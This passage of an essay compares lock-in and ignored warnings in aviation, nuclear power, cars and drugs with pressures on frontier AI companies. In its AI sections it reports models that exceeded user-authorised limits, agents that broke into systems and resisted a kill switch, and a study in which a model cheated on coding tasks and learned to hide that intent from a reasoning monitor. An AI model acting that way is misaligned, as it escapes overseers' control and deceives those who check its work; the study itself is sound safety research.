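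Keeping the old design also let Boeing avoid some modern requirements. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that shows pilots faults and helps them decide which to deal with first. The FAA exempted the MAX after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. It could do this because Boeing had applied in January 2012 to have the MAX approved as an amended version of an existing type.

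The MAX carried two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one of them. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct any malfunction, though most did not know that MCAS existed. On 29 October 2018, a replacement sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on a flight the previous day, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. That crew did not record what they had done. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

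Boeing's 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737 did not force every later choice. Airbus also put new engines on an old design, without comparable crashes, and MCAS could have used both of the sensors already installed. Comparing the sensors would have raised the question of what pilots should do when the readings differed, and perhaps whether they needed more training, though that link is an inference. When the MAX began returning to service in late 2020, it had the same airframe, but MCAS compared both sensors and pilots had to train in a simulator. Before the crashes, those changes would have been costly mainly because of the promise Boeing had made to airlines.

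A minor fault on the same aircraft also turned out to be easier to fix than Boeing's plans implied. Boeing had certified the MAX with a standard alert for sensor disagreement, then learned in 2017 that the alert did not work on aircraft without an optional display, which more than 80 per cent lacked. It planned to fix it in about 2020, when a later version of the MAX would enter service. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent new requirements to the supplier in November 2018, and the FAA approved the corrected software in February 2019. Boeing and the FAA both judged that the alert was not critical to safety, which may explain why Boeing had planned to wait.

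Money already spent can also put pressure on a regulator. In late 2018 Boeing stopped fitting a copper foil that protected the 787's wing fuel tanks from lightning, and it built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019, but their managers overturned the decision a week later, after Boeing appealed. One FAA official told investigators that he saw building the wings early as gaming the system, because Boeing could argue that it would lose millions of dollars if it had to scrap them. Boeing delivered none of the aircraft before approval, and the FAA's head of aviation safety considered the financial risk to be Boeing's.

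### Light-water reactors

Lock-in can also affect a whole industry, even when no firm has made a promise that it could break. Nearly all nuclear power plants cool their cores with ordinary water, although many engineers considered other designs better. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes this largely to a head start. The US Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, which need a compact power source. When governments and utilities wanted civilian plants in the 1950s and 1960s, the Navy's design was the one that American firms knew how to build. An existing design was also more attractive because the United States was anxious to show a working civilian reactor before the Soviet Union and Britain pulled ahead.

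Cowan's explanation depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. Builders learned from each light-water plant, and each one made the next buyer more confident. A better design that few people had built looked riskier and cost more, so it attracted too few orders to catch up. Westinghouse and General Electric widened the gap in the mid-1960s by selling plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. Yet Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power and, like Cowan, attributes the outcome largely to factors outside the technology.

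The choice affected safety because a light-water core can overheat and melt within hours if it loses its water, whereas the large mass of graphite in many gas-cooled designs heats up slowly. The industry responded by adding emergency cooling systems and stronger containment to the same basic reactor. It is harder to judge whether another design would have done better overall, because nobody ran the alternative on the same scale. Britain stayed with gas cooling, and its Dungeness B plant, begun in 1965, first generated power in 1983. More practice might have shortened that delay, which is Cowan's point, but the design might also have been hard to build.

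*Entrapment in large technology systems*, a study of a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, argues that nobody would invest in such risky projects without commitments from financiers and governments. But the same commitments then keep inferior technologies in use long after they should have ended, especially where producers are close to the state. The study recommends paying much more attention to keeping choices reversible.

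### The Ford Pinto

People often cite the Ford Pinto as a car that its maker knew was dangerous but didn't fix because of the cost. Ford began designing it in 1968 to compete with small imports such as the Volkswagen Beetle, with a target weight of 2,000 pounds and a target price of $2,000. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court described a rushed project in which styling came before engineering. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a rear collision.

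So far this resembles the MAX, but the court also heard that the car was cheap to improve. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 a car. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars and fitted a shield to protect the tank, without a redesign. The evidence suggests Ford was motivated more by saving money than trapped by its earlier choice.

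The most famous evidence against Ford is a memo that set $137 million in costs against $49.5 million in benefits. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and Ford wrote it for the federal safety regulator, using the regulator's own dollar value for a life. Popular accounts claimed 500 deaths or more, while the regulator had counted 27 people killed in fires after rear-end collisions. In 1975 and 1976 Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of the cars on the road and had 1.9 per cent of the fatal accidents with fire. Schwartz's figures do not clear Ford, because Pintos had a worse record than other small cars for deaths from fire after rear-end collisions. But they do make the Pinto a poor example of a firm calmly trading its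 customers' lives for a few dollars, although writers usually present it as one.

### Which commitments bind AI companies

An AI company can give up a model far more easily than Boeing could give up an aircraft, because it expects to replace the model within months, but other choices are harder for it to reverse.

| Commitment | Cost of reversing it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| A released model on the company's own servers | Low | Very little |
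| A base model, the result of pre-training | Hundreds of millions of dollars and months of work | Every later version built on it |
| Data centres and chip contracts | Very high; the rent is due regardless | How long the company can go without selling |
| A training method | High for a company that changes alone | Which safety tools work |
| Products built on AI agents | Rises as customers come to rely on them | How closely people can supervise the agents |
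| Investors' expectations | Falls if the company warned them early | How far it can slow down |

Chips can run many kinds of model, so data centres commit a company to an expense more than to any design. Strictly speaking, a company should ignore rent it owes either way when deciding whether to delay a launch, but one with commitments as large as Anthropic's needs the revenue that a delay would postpone.

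The training method looks most like the light-water reactor. The leading companies all pre-train large language models and then refine them with reinforcement learning. Every year of practice makes this method cheaper and better understood, so an organisation with a different idea starts far behind. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It started with about $30 million, much less than a leading company spends on one model.

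However, lock-in to a method is weaker in software than in reactors. When OpenAI released a model in September 2024 that reasoned at length before answering, its main competitors had similar models within about six months. The industry can change quickly when a new method improves performance. A method that only made models safer would not spread the same way, because a company that adopted it alone would fall behind.

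Agents, which companies sell on their ability to work with little supervision, are the closest parallel to Boeing's promise about simulators. Requiring a person to approve every risky action would make agents safer but remove part of what customers paid for. If a company has promised unattended work, or if customers have cut the staff who used to do the checking, this requirement becomes expensive in the way that simulator training was for Boeing. Contracts between AI companies and their customers are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any contain a penalty like the one in Boeing's contract with Southwest.

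Investors constrain a company less if it has warned them, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, that precautions might slow its progress. By putting off its share offering, OpenAI avoids, for now, the quarterly scrutiny that listed companies face.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised. The model was nearly finished, and the inequality above makes it unlikely that an aircraft would be shelved so late over a safety finding.

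OpenAI could do so partly because it reportedly plans to reuse the base model. That would preserve the most expensive part of the work, and OpenAI would lose the later refinement and some months of sales. Reuse is harmless if the problem arose during refinement, where a model learns how to pursue tasks. If the problem arose in pre-training, or if the refinement method tends to produce models that exceed their authority, the next version could have the same fault. It is unclear from the press reports which is true.

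The ability to monitor what a model is thinking may be harder to recover once lost. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a second AI system can read those steps for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent. When the researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

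The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This removes a safeguard that the company cannot simply add back. Restoring it might require training differently, and perhaps accepting a less capable model at first. Customers have little reason to pay for reasoning that a monitor can read, so a company under pressure from rivals has little commercial reason to preserve it. The decline is not in itself evidence of haste, since longer training or a more capable model could cause it even without competition.

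### How far design lock-in transfers

Lock-in to a single product transfers only weakly to frontier AI. A company that controls its own servers can withdraw a model, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is direct evidence that a company will sometimes do so before launch. Lock-in to a training method and to autonomous products transfers better, because the causes that Cowan and the MAX investigators identified are present in AI. Practice favours the established method, and companies sell autonomy, which closer supervision would weaken. So far this evidence is about incentives. No public document from an AI company shows staff rejecting a safety feature to protect a promise to customers, as Boeing's 2013 records do.

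## Internal warnings that do not stop a launch

The Boeing engineer who proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator at least reached managers who could have said yes. Many warnings don't get that far. A warning about a dangerous product can fail at five points:

- Nobody voices it, because the people who know are afraid, unsure or bound by contract.
- Whoever hears it does not pass it up to someone who could stop the product.
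- The person who could stop the product does not believe it.
- That person believes it but cares more about schedule or cost.
- The company keeps it from the regulator, which might have acted where the company would not.

A remedy for one of these often does nothing about the others. Protecting staff who speak up, for example, won't change the mind of a manager who has listened and decided to go ahead.

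Famous cases are a poor guide to how often warnings are ignored and how often concerns are never raised. Merck's scientists discussed Vioxx's possible heart risk before the drug went on sale, an Uber employee emailed executives about careless testing days before one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian, and testers had doubts about a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released anyway. Somebody spoke up in all three cases, but investigators rarely find evidence of concerns that nobody raised. Hindsight also makes the correct warning look more obvious than it was to a manager who had received many alarming memos.

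### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-10 in a race with Lockheed, which was building a similar aircraft, the L-1011 TriStar, for the same airlines. According to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of the design, the market had room for only two makers of wide-body airliners, and Boeing was already one of them with its 747. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, eight months before the TriStar.

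The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against the latches that held it shut. A baggage handler closed the latches with an electric motor, then pulled down an outside handle that slid locking pins into place and closed a small vent door. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to jam and leave the vent open, which would keep the aircraft from pressurizing. But a handler who pulled hard enough could bend a rod in the mechanism, which let the handle go down and the vent close without the pins in place. If the door came off in flight, the hold lost its air at once, and the pressure in the cabin above could push the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail.

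In a 1969 analysis, Convair, the subcontractor that built the door, listed several ways a door fault could cause a fatal accident, according to *Destination Disaster* (1976) by the Sunday Times reporters Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page. McDonnell Douglas left that possibility out of the analyses it sent to the FAA. In 1970 the hold suddenly lost pressure in a ground test, and the floor gave way. Airlines also sent McDonnell Douglas more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the door, according to *Air Safety*, a 1976 episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

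On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 with 67 people on board lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged some of the controls. The aircraft was lightly loaded, and the crew landed it by varying engine thrust.

### The Applegate memorandum

Fifteen days later Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote a memo to his superior, J.B. Hurt. Wikipedia's *Dan Applegate* reproduces part of it. Applegate began with Convair's legal liability. He wrote that the latching system had become steadily less safe since 1968 and cited the 1970 test. He expected cargo doors to come open during the DC-10's twenty or more years of service, and thought this would usually destroy the aircraft.

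Hurt did not dispute the facts in his reply, but he was worried about the contract, which contained what *DC-10 Case* calls a "reliance clause". If Convair disagreed with McDonnell Douglas's design philosophy, it had to object at the design stage or pay for any changes that later proved necessary. This gave Convair a good reason to object early, but an even stronger reason to keep quiet after that stage. DC-10s were already coming off the production line, so Convair might have had to pay for refitting them. Its managers never took Applegate's concerns to McDonnell Douglas.

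Hurt believed the warning but gave more weight to the cost. Competition with Lockheed mattered at most indirectly, by getting aircraft onto the production line before anyone had settled what to do about the door. A subcontractor with the same contract clause might have kept quiet even if McDonnell Douglas had no rival.

### A telephone call in place of an order

Even without Applegate's warning, the FAA knew from the Windsor accident that the door was dangerous. Its staff drafted an airworthiness directive, a public, legally binding order that sets a deadline for repairs. John Shaffer, who ran the FAA, then spoke by telephone to Jackson McGowen, the head of McDonnell Douglas's airliner division. They agreed that the company would fix the doors through service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow. Shaffer said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that they had expected to fix every aircraft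 by that Friday evening.

On 6 July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue orders, asked the FAA to go further and require a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were fully engaged, and vents to relieve the pressure on the cabin floor. The FAA required neither.

*DC-10 Case* attributes the informal agreement to the race with Lockheed. An order would have drawn attention to the fault and helped Lockheed, and the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. This is plausible, but the entry cites no document in which Shaffer or McGowen mentioned Lockheed. Shaffer's own explanation was that they knew what the problem was and how to fix it. The FAA also often declined to order changes the NTSB had recommended. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported the NTSB's estimate that only about half of its recommended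 design changes became compulsory.

### The Paris crash

One DC-10, known as Ship 29, was still at McDonnell Douglas's plant when the bulletins went out. Company records showed every change as complete, but workers had never fitted a support plate that would have stopped a handler from forcing the handle. Turkish Airlines later bought the aircraft.

On 3 March 1974, a handler at Orly airport in Paris closed Ship 29's rear cargo door and noticed nothing unusual. McDonnell Douglas had added a small window so staff could check the locking pins, but nobody looked through it. The door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor of the full cabin collapsed and cut the control cables, and all 346 people on board died.

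The FAA issued its first mandatory order on the door three days later. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) objected that the order fell short of the board's 1972 advice, and asked the FAA to require a redesigned lock that McDonnell Douglas had described in a bulletin the previous October. NTSB staff who inspected modified aircraft also found the pins hard to see through the new window, even with a flashlight.

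| Warning | Who received it | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Convair's analysis of door faults, 1969 | McDonnell Douglas | Kept from the regulator |
| Applegate's memo, June 1972 | Convair's managers | Outweighed by cost, so never passed to McDonnell Douglas |
| Windsor accident, June 1972 | McDonnell Douglas and the FAA | Believed, but they chose a voluntary fix |
| NTSB's advice, July 1972 | The FAA | Outweighed, or lost to confidence in the bulletins |
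| Missing plate on Ship 29 | Nobody | Never voiced, because the records showed the plate in place |

In its later account of the crash, the FAA doubts that an order in 1972 would have saved Ship 29, because the records already showed the work as done. Critics reply that McDonnell Douglas would have taken an order more seriously. The FAA's doubt is most convincing for an order that only repeated the bulletins. An order that also required floor vents, as the NTSB had advised, would have given the aircraft a second defence that did not depend on the plate.

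Companies later failed to share another warning about the DC-10. Some airlines used a forklift to remove a wing engine together with the pylon that holds it, which saved more than 200 hours of labour. Continental Airlines twice had to repair cracked pylons, and McDonnell Douglas knew about the cracks. American Airlines used the same method, but neither it nor the FAA found out, because no rule required anyone to report the cracks. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago, and 273 people died.

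### Contracts that kept AI staff quiet

OpenAI used its contracts to prevent criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and forbade them to mention the agreement. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

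Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI removed the terms and began releasing former staff from them. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

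In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked the companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve any.

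Kokotajlo also described a case in which a safety board could not assess the risk because nobody had consulted it. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India, using OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced it on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, said that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately replied to the agency, though Anthropic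 had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

In posts that Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translated at length, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. By his account, people at OpenAI disbelieved the warning, or at least paid it little attention, while people at Anthropic accepted it but gave more weight to the race.

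Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But he feared that it would have to cut corners or skip oversight steps as the pressure grew. He had worked there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen, and he left before any of his shares vested.

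The most notable reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hurt had also accepted Applegate's facts, but in a private memo that the public saw only after the crash.

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability tiers. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He criticized iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He told WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*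 (2026) that this approach had worked well for chatbots, but that AI agents needed far more redundancy, like that at an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

His examples included the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks he should have stayed and argued for change, but says the company's speed made this almost impossible. This kind of failure to pass warnings up does not require a hostile manager, since a company that is always preparing the next launch may never have time to reconsider how it launches.

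OpenAI told People Matters that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its pauses in August and September and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra support this claim, but they do not address Robinson's main complaint, because a company that stops after each incident is still learning about its problems from incidents.

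### Public fears and private defects

Warnings seem much less hidden in AI than they were at McDonnell Douglas. Applegate's memo became public through lawsuits after 346 people had died, whereas Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views overnight. Dario Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, while nobody in charge of the DC-10 told the public that the aircraft might be too dangerous to build.

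But Applegate named a latch, a test and the accident he expected, while Coxon and Robinson described a general danger and a way of working, and the incidents Robinson cited were already public. Staff can now say that they are frightened, but it is less clear whether they can publish a particular test result, which would normally be confidential. No memo like Applegate's has leaked from an AI company, which could mean that none exists or that one has stayed internal.

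Frequent general warnings can also become less convincing. Some sceptics think that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon felt he had to deny that his posts were a marketing stunt. A lawmaker who has heard for years that AI might kill everyone has no easy way to tell when the speaker has learned something new. Specific claims that outsiders could check would be easier to believe, but the companies keep those private.

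Coxon's account of Anthropic also shows why believing in the danger may not stop a launch. Convair's managers had no safety argument for keeping quiet to avoid a bill, but a company that expects a less careful rival to take its place can argue that going ahead is safer. Whether that is true depends on what rivals would do, so more evidence about the danger of the company's own model won't settle the argument.

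AI companies have nonetheless reacted better to a near miss than the maker of the DC-10 did. After Windsor, McDonnell Douglas and the FAA kept the aircraft flying with a voluntary fix. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents' break-ins, though caution was easier for them because they could stop training without grounding anyone's fleet. In public, at least, they seem to have responded more to the incidents than to years of argument from their own staff.

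### Whistleblower protection

Most evidence on whistleblowing in other industries concerns fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage whistleblowing more than promises of protection do.

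Legal protection for whistleblowers has often been weak in practice. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. In the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage, though some complaints must have lacked merit. Cases can also take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint in 2017 that the company had retaliated against him for reporting defects, and the case was still open when he died in March 2024.

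California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American whistleblower law written for AI staff. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the problem. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least once a quarter. Sharing reports with directors makes it harder for a middle manager like Hurt to keep a warning to himself.

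The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pre-training researcher such as Coxon would probably fall outside it, and the act does not cover posts on X. Robinson's job was closer to the definition, but he also went public, and his complaint about culture might not count as a specific danger.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would also cover former employees and contractors, and it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. This was the gap that the 2024 letter described. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of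 2025.

Protection only helps if somebody can act on what employees report. Let $v$ be the chance that someone who sees a danger voices it, $c$ the chance that the company then stops the launch, and $r$ the chance that an outside authority hears of the danger and stops the launch if the company does not. The chance that the danger stops the launch is

$$P = v\,[\,c + (1-c)\,r\,].$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that staff voice a serious concern 70 per cent of the time ($v = 0.7$) and that the company then stops the launch 10 per cent of the time ($c = 0.1$). If no outside authority can act, perfect protection for staff raises the chance that the launch is stopped ($P$) only from 7 to 10 per cent. If an authority stopped half the launches that the company would not ($r = 0.5$), $P$ would be about 39 per cent with no better protection and 55 per cent with perfect protection. SB 53 lets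 the attorney general seek fines when a developer breaks the act, but gives nobody the power to block a release, so $r$ is low.

Whistleblower protection would have done little for the DC-10 for the same reason. Applegate did speak up, and nothing suggests that Convair punished him. If he had gone to the FAA, he could have told it about the 1970 test and the history of the latches, but the agency's head had already seen what a failed door could do and had chosen not to issue an order.

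### How far ignored warnings transfer

The early failure points transfer only partly to frontier AI. OpenAI's old contracts show that an AI company will suppress criticism when it can. But OpenAI dropped those terms within days of their becoming public, and AI staff now speak more openly than aircraft engineers did in 1972. Staff are still limited in what they can reveal about particular models, so outsiders cannot rule out that a warning was buried.

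The danger that a company will believe a warning but launch anyway because of competition transfers more strongly, because frontier AI companies have rivals and no regulator with the power that Shaffer chose not to use. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who left, and Coxon, the most widely read of them, said he had not seen this happen at Anthropic. The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim. No public record yet shows an AI company accepting a specific internal warning about a model and releasing the model unchanged because a competitor was close.

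## How quickly harm is noticed and corrected

Dan Applegate could write his memo because he knew how the DC-10's door might fail. Many products hurt people in ways that nobody predicted or that look like bad luck, and the maker keeps selling them until someone traces the harm to the product. The detection lag is the time between the first harm and the discovery that the product caused it. The number of people hurt during the lag is roughly the added risk to each user multiplied by the number of users, so a firm that rushes to sell widely hurts more people in the same time.

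### What sets the detection lag

The background rate, which is how often the harm occurs without the product, usually matters most. Suppose a harm strikes a share $p_1$ of people each year without the product and $p_2$ with it. Researchers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, need about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

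people in each group. To see a yearly risk rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 people in each group. To see it rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500.

A product's harm is much easier to spot when it is an illness that people otherwise almost never get. If an illness strikes one person in a million and a product raises the risk to one in a thousand, 10,000 users will yield about ten cases, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Two such patients in one hospital would make a doctor suspicious, even without a trial. A product that doubles a 1 per cent risk harms ten times as many people, but its 100 extra cases per 10,000 users are harder to notice because about 100 would have occurred anyway.

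Delay also makes causes harder to identify. A phone that catches fire in someone's hand leaves little doubt about what happened, but an illness that begins three years after the first dose of a drug has many possible explanations, and a six-month trial would end before it appeared.

Injury counts also mean little unless someone knows how many people used the product. Airlines log every flight, but nobody keeps a full list of who took a particular painkiller. Regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, but few doctors would think to report a heart attack in a 65-year-old as one. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a study of British patients, puts under-reporting of serious reactions at more than 90 per cent.

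A product's maker often has the best data on its harms, and it also decides what to look for. Competition discourages it from looking, because a firm that finds a fault in its own product loses customers to a rival that never checked. But the rival also has a strong incentive to publicise the fault, which can lead to harm being noticed and corrected sooner.

### Vioxx

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining, so long-term users often get ulcers. Vioxx blocked only the other enzyme, COX-2, as did Celebrex, which Searle and Pfizer sold. American regulators approved Celebrex in December 1998 and Vioxx in May 1999. Both drugs cost far more than the older painkillers, and the makers of each ran large trials to show that their drug was easier on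 the stomach.

Vioxx blocked COX-2, which also helps the body make a substance that prevents clots, so a heart risk was plausible from the start. After the drug was withdrawn, the Wall Street Journal reported emails from 1997 in which a Merck scientist worried that patients who took Vioxx without aspirin would have more heart attacks than a comparison group. A colleague suggested keeping people at high risk of heart trouble out of the trial so that the difference would not show.

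Merck's stomach trial, VIGOR, gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. But 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, according to data Merck sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. Detecting a difference that large takes about 2,900 people in each group, and VIGOR had about 4,000.

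Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle this. But for Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third. The published paper also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which made the gap between the two drugs look smaller. Merck said they had happened after the trial's cut-off date, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* later published a formal expression of concern about the paper.

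A trial designed to measure heart risk could have answered the question. Merck executives considered one in May 2000 but decided against it. According to a slide from their discussions, which the New York Times described in 2004, there was no "compelling marketing need" for it. Merck's published paper on a different trial omitted the deaths of some participants. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, quotes the paper's first author as saying that Merck wrote the first draft and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". Vioxx's label carried a heart warning from April 2002, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* notes, but Merck still sold about $2.5 billion of the drug in 2003.

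The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo to test a new use for the drug, preventing growths in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes, or 16 extra for every 1,000 people. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than four years after VIGOR.

Merck maintained that Vioxx became dangerous only after 18 months of use. If so, most customers had stopped taking it before the danger began, and naproxen's supposed protective effect was still needed to explain the results of VIGOR, in which the typical patient was followed for nine months. In 2006 Merck admitted that it had misdescribed the statistical test behind the 18-month claim, and the journal that had published the claim withdrew it.

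Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Early Identification* suggests up to 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, by applying APPROVe's 16 per 1,000 to the drug's 80 million users. This treats people who took Vioxx briefly as if they had taken it daily for up to three years. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 20 million of the users were American, so the first method would give 320,000 there. *Of Sophists* cites Graham for an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. Merck and some of Graham's superiors disputed his figures, which depend on assumptions about how sick the users were to begin with. When a drug doubles the risk of a common disease, researchers cannot tell which cases it caused and have to estimate the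 excess.

Competition probably lengthened the delay, because a trial of Vioxx's heart risks would have threatened sales while Celebrex was available. But a monopolist with a $2.5 billion drug would also have been reluctant to run one. Competition also helped expose the harm, since Merck ran VIGOR partly to gain a market advantage.

### Shorter and longer lags

Other products had very different background rates, and their makers took from months to more than a decade to correct them.

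| Product | First harm | Cause recognised | Correction | Main influence on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2018 | Grounded March 2019 | Investigators examine every airliner crash |
| Vioxx | From May 1999 | Signal in 2000, accepted in 2004 | Withdrawn September 2004 | Heart attacks are common anyway |
| Volkswagen diesels | From about 2008 | 2014–2015 | US sales stopped September 2015 | Nobody could identify a victim, and software hid the fault |
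| Takata airbags | First known rupture in 2004 | First recall in 2008 | Nationwide US recall in 2015 | Ruptures were rare and took years to begin |

Regulators understood the danger of the 737 MAX within days of the first crash. In November 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading. In December, its own staff estimated that without a software fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House committee's report. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second MAX crashed before it was ready.

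Takata's airbags used ammonium nitrate, which was cheaper than its rivals' propellants but degraded over years of heat and humidity. Some airbags then exploded with too much force and sprayed the driver with metal. Almost nothing else causes such injuries, but a rare harm is easy to recognise only if somebody sees several cases together. Takata and Honda dismissed the first known rupture as an anomaly, and in 2014 Florida police initially suspected that a woman killed by an airbag had been stabbed.

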